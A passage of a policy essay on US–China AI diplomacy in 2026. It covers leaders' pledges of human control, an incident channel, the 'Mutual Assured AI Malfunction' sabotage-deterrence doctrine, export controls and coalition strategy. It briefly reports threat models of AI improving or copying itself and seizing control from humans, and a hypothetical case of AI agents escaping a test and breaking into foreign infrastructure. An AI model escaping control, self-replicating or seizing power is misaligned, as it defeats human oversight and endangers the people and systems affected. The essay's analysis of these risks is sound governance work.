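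The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how, around 2021 and 2022, American officials' general concern about the misuse of advanced AI turned into a concern about China in particular. Their view could presumably change again, and they could stop seeing AI mainly as a contest with China.

President Xi talks about control more readily than Trump does. At the White House in September he said that both countries must ensure that AI "is always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). He said much the same in Shenzhen, according to a Chinese state news agency report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). His language is more cautious than Trump's, but it is weak evidence that he would accept a limit, because a leader who is confident that his government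 can control AI has little reason to fear winning.

### Alarm and regulation inside China

Some leading Chinese scientists are worried about AI improving itself, the process that would drive a takeoff. In March 2024 Chinese and Western researchers, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. That September a Chinese standards committee published a voluntary safety framework that warned of AI one day acquiring outside resources, replicating itself and trying to seize control from humans.

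China's binding rules regulate companies' conduct rather than the pace of AI development. Its measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies to assess the security of certain public services, register their algorithms and keep the output consistent with "core socialist values". The measures exempt developers who do not offer their systems to the public in China, so a company could use a model internally to build its successor without falling under them.

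Public fear of AI seems much weaker in China than in the United States. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The survey predates the incidents of 2026, and online samples in China lean towards educated city dwellers. But public opinion matters less in a country without competitive elections. A few frightened members of the Politburo might commit China to a limit within a week, perhaps without people outside the country knowing they were frightened, whereas the United States would need the votes of 67 senators to approve a treaty.

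### How far behind China is

Estimates of China's lag are shorter for AI models than for chips. Scher and colleagues put the lag in models at about six months, and Amodei puts it at 6 to 12 months. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that China is "probably many years behind" in chips. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates imply that China had roughly a tenth of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

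These sources have interests of their own. Amodei's company competes with Chinese developers, and Bessent was defending his government's export policy. Their general account is still plausible, because Chinese developers can learn from American models and published methods even without the chips to be the first to train the next generation.

A large lead makes a limit harder to agree on. In the small-risk case above, a country certain to win would score 8 if both raced, more than the 0 it would get from a limit. Its rival would score −28 and would much prefer a limit. The leader therefore has to be more afraid than the follower before it will agree. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. If he is right, neither government sees itself as the certain loser,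 who would gain most from a limit.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the U.S. and Chinese governments held a first round of AI talks shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. On 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for the two countries to tell each other about AI incidents. The Chinese and American texts, shown side by side in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the Chinese text says "AI" where the American one says "SI".

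Three days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, though China was willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026).

The incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says that if AI agents escaped from an American company's test and broke into Chinese infrastructure, Beijing might take it for an attack, and it is unclear how Washington would prove otherwise. An investor in the same article asks what would count as an incident and who would staff each end of the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make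 its own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for passing them on. California usually gives companies 15 days to report such incidents, which would be slow for a hotline.

According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. No written statement from the meeting includes this. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI but no military limits. The idea extends a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the new understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

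The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but he gave no details. This was a change for a president who had resisted such rules. He told a Fox News reporter that both countries wanted "moderate regulations", but said he would not accept rules that "destroy trillions of dollars of value". That condition probably excludes most capability limits. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution had said before the meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

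None of this yet limits what either country may build. It could still make a later limit easier, since officials who have exchanged incident reports and testing methods for a year have some basis for judging each other's honesty. Whether that would be enough depends on how frightened the two governments are. A hotline and some good meetings might satisfy a government that needs to be 11% confident its rival would keep to the limit, but one that needs to be 73% confident would want inspectors.

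### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of restraint that needs neither trust nor a treaty. They argue that if one country made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals would have reason to act first because the country might lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or succeed and be able to threaten their survival. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and they think it already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

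The sabotage could begin with covert operations that spoil a training run and go as far as missile strikes on data centres. To keep the arrangement stable, "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends that governments tell each other in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside the centres.

Parts of this have precedents. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites US and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and Allied sabotage of Germany's in the Second World War. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

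The proposal is attractive largely because it could work even if nobody feared losing control of AI. In the small-risk case, a country that races alone scores 14. If sabotage would leave it with −10 instead, racing stops being worthwhile once the chance of successful sabotage exceeds 14 ÷ 24, or about 58%. But the rival has to notice the project first. If it had a 70% chance of noticing in time and an 80% chance of then succeeding, the overall chance of successful sabotage would be 56%, and racing would still be just worthwhile.

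A rapid takeoff would probably be harder for a rival state to detect than to sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says that stability requires each side to be able to see enough of the other's work and to sabotage it. A software intelligence explosion could happen without any new construction, in data centres that a rival has watched for years. METR had Anthropic's help in measuring the company's speed-up, but a foreign intelligence service would have no such help. It could miss a real takeoff, or attack a project that was no threat.

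The danger of escalation depends partly on how good computer security is. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence promising because it slows both sides, but warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only missiles would be left to deter them. A country might then fire on a data centre and risk nuclear war. This conflicts with the security pause that Christiano wants, because the defences that keep out thieves would also keep out saboteurs. Better security could therefore make a unilateral pause safer but mutual deterrence more violent.

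For these reasons, MAIM seems more useful as a penalty for breaking an agreement than as a replacement for one. Inspectors could let each side see enough of the other's projects, and an agreed limit would make clear which projects were provocative, so governments wouldn't have to guess what a rival would tolerate.

### What a country could do alone

A leading country can slow down for a while without being overtaken. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and China continues at its usual speed. American developers could stop for six months or work at half speed for twelve. Either would delay their progress by six months and leave the two countries level, and any further slowdown would put the United States behind.

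The lead may last longer than that, because a follower that learns by copying will slow down when there is less to copy. Even so, the AI Futures Project's plan to pause first and negotiate later would probably have to produce an agreement within months.

Theft could remove most of the time that a lead gives a developer to wait. A nine-month lead offers little protection if a rival steals each new model a month after it is trained. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained an AI able to replace its researchers in the near future, China could probably steal the training recipe and might get the weights too. The weights would let China use that model, and the recipe would help it train the next one.

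A shortage of chips would reduce the effect of the theft, because China could run fewer copies of the AI it stole. In the worked model of a takeoff, a country with a tenth of the chips would progress about a quarter as fast from the same starting point, so its first doubling would take a year instead of three months. But that compares whole countries. An American company has only some of its country's chips, so if the Chinese government pooled most of China's chips in one project, it might come much closer to matching that company.

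This is why Amodei wants to slow down and keep the export controls. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chip-making tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. The argument is reasonable, but export controls also give China grounds to suspect that a proposed limit is another way to keep it behind. The Soviet Union suspected the same of the Baruch Plan.

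### Whether a coalition could leave China out

Amodei's plan begins with coordination among democracies. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* replies that if AI is as dangerous as he says, its governance must extend beyond one coalition. The institute wants a United Nations process on verification before the next major leap in capability, and a body that could restrict the most dangerous systems and has legitimacy beyond any single bloc. This is close to Beijing's stated preference for the UN, but slow negotiations are poorly suited to a takeoff that might begin in 2027.

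A coalition without China could still bind the companies most likely to start a takeoff, since nearly all the leading ones are American. It would gain about as much time as its lead over China, perhaps a little more if it also cut off China's chip supplies. To do that, it would need the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, whose companies make the most advanced chips, their memory, or the equipment used to produce them. Together with the United States, these countries could greatly slow the growth of China's computing power. They could not take away the chips China already has or stop it from making its own. Trump said in November that China would make its own chips if the United States didn't sell to it.

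Taiwan would be the most exposed. Any coalition would need its chip factories, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists the destruction of chip supply chains among the extreme forms of sabotage. China also claims the island. Taiwan's government might reasonably ask for protection before agreeing to enforce a limit on China.

On 16 November the United States tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in overseas data centres, according to CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*. Enforcing the new rules requires honest records from the operators and often help from the host government, which may value the investment more than the restriction. Trump has also said he will not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. That would leave fewer American chips overseas to track, but countries that lost the business could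 buy Chinese hardware as it improved, and Washington would have less influence over how they used it.

Scher and colleagues expect a developer elsewhere to catch up in a couple of years if nobody stops it, so even a deal between the United States and China would eventually need other countries' cooperation. A Gulf state with cheap energy, plenty of money and many chips would be an obvious place for a developer to try catching up.
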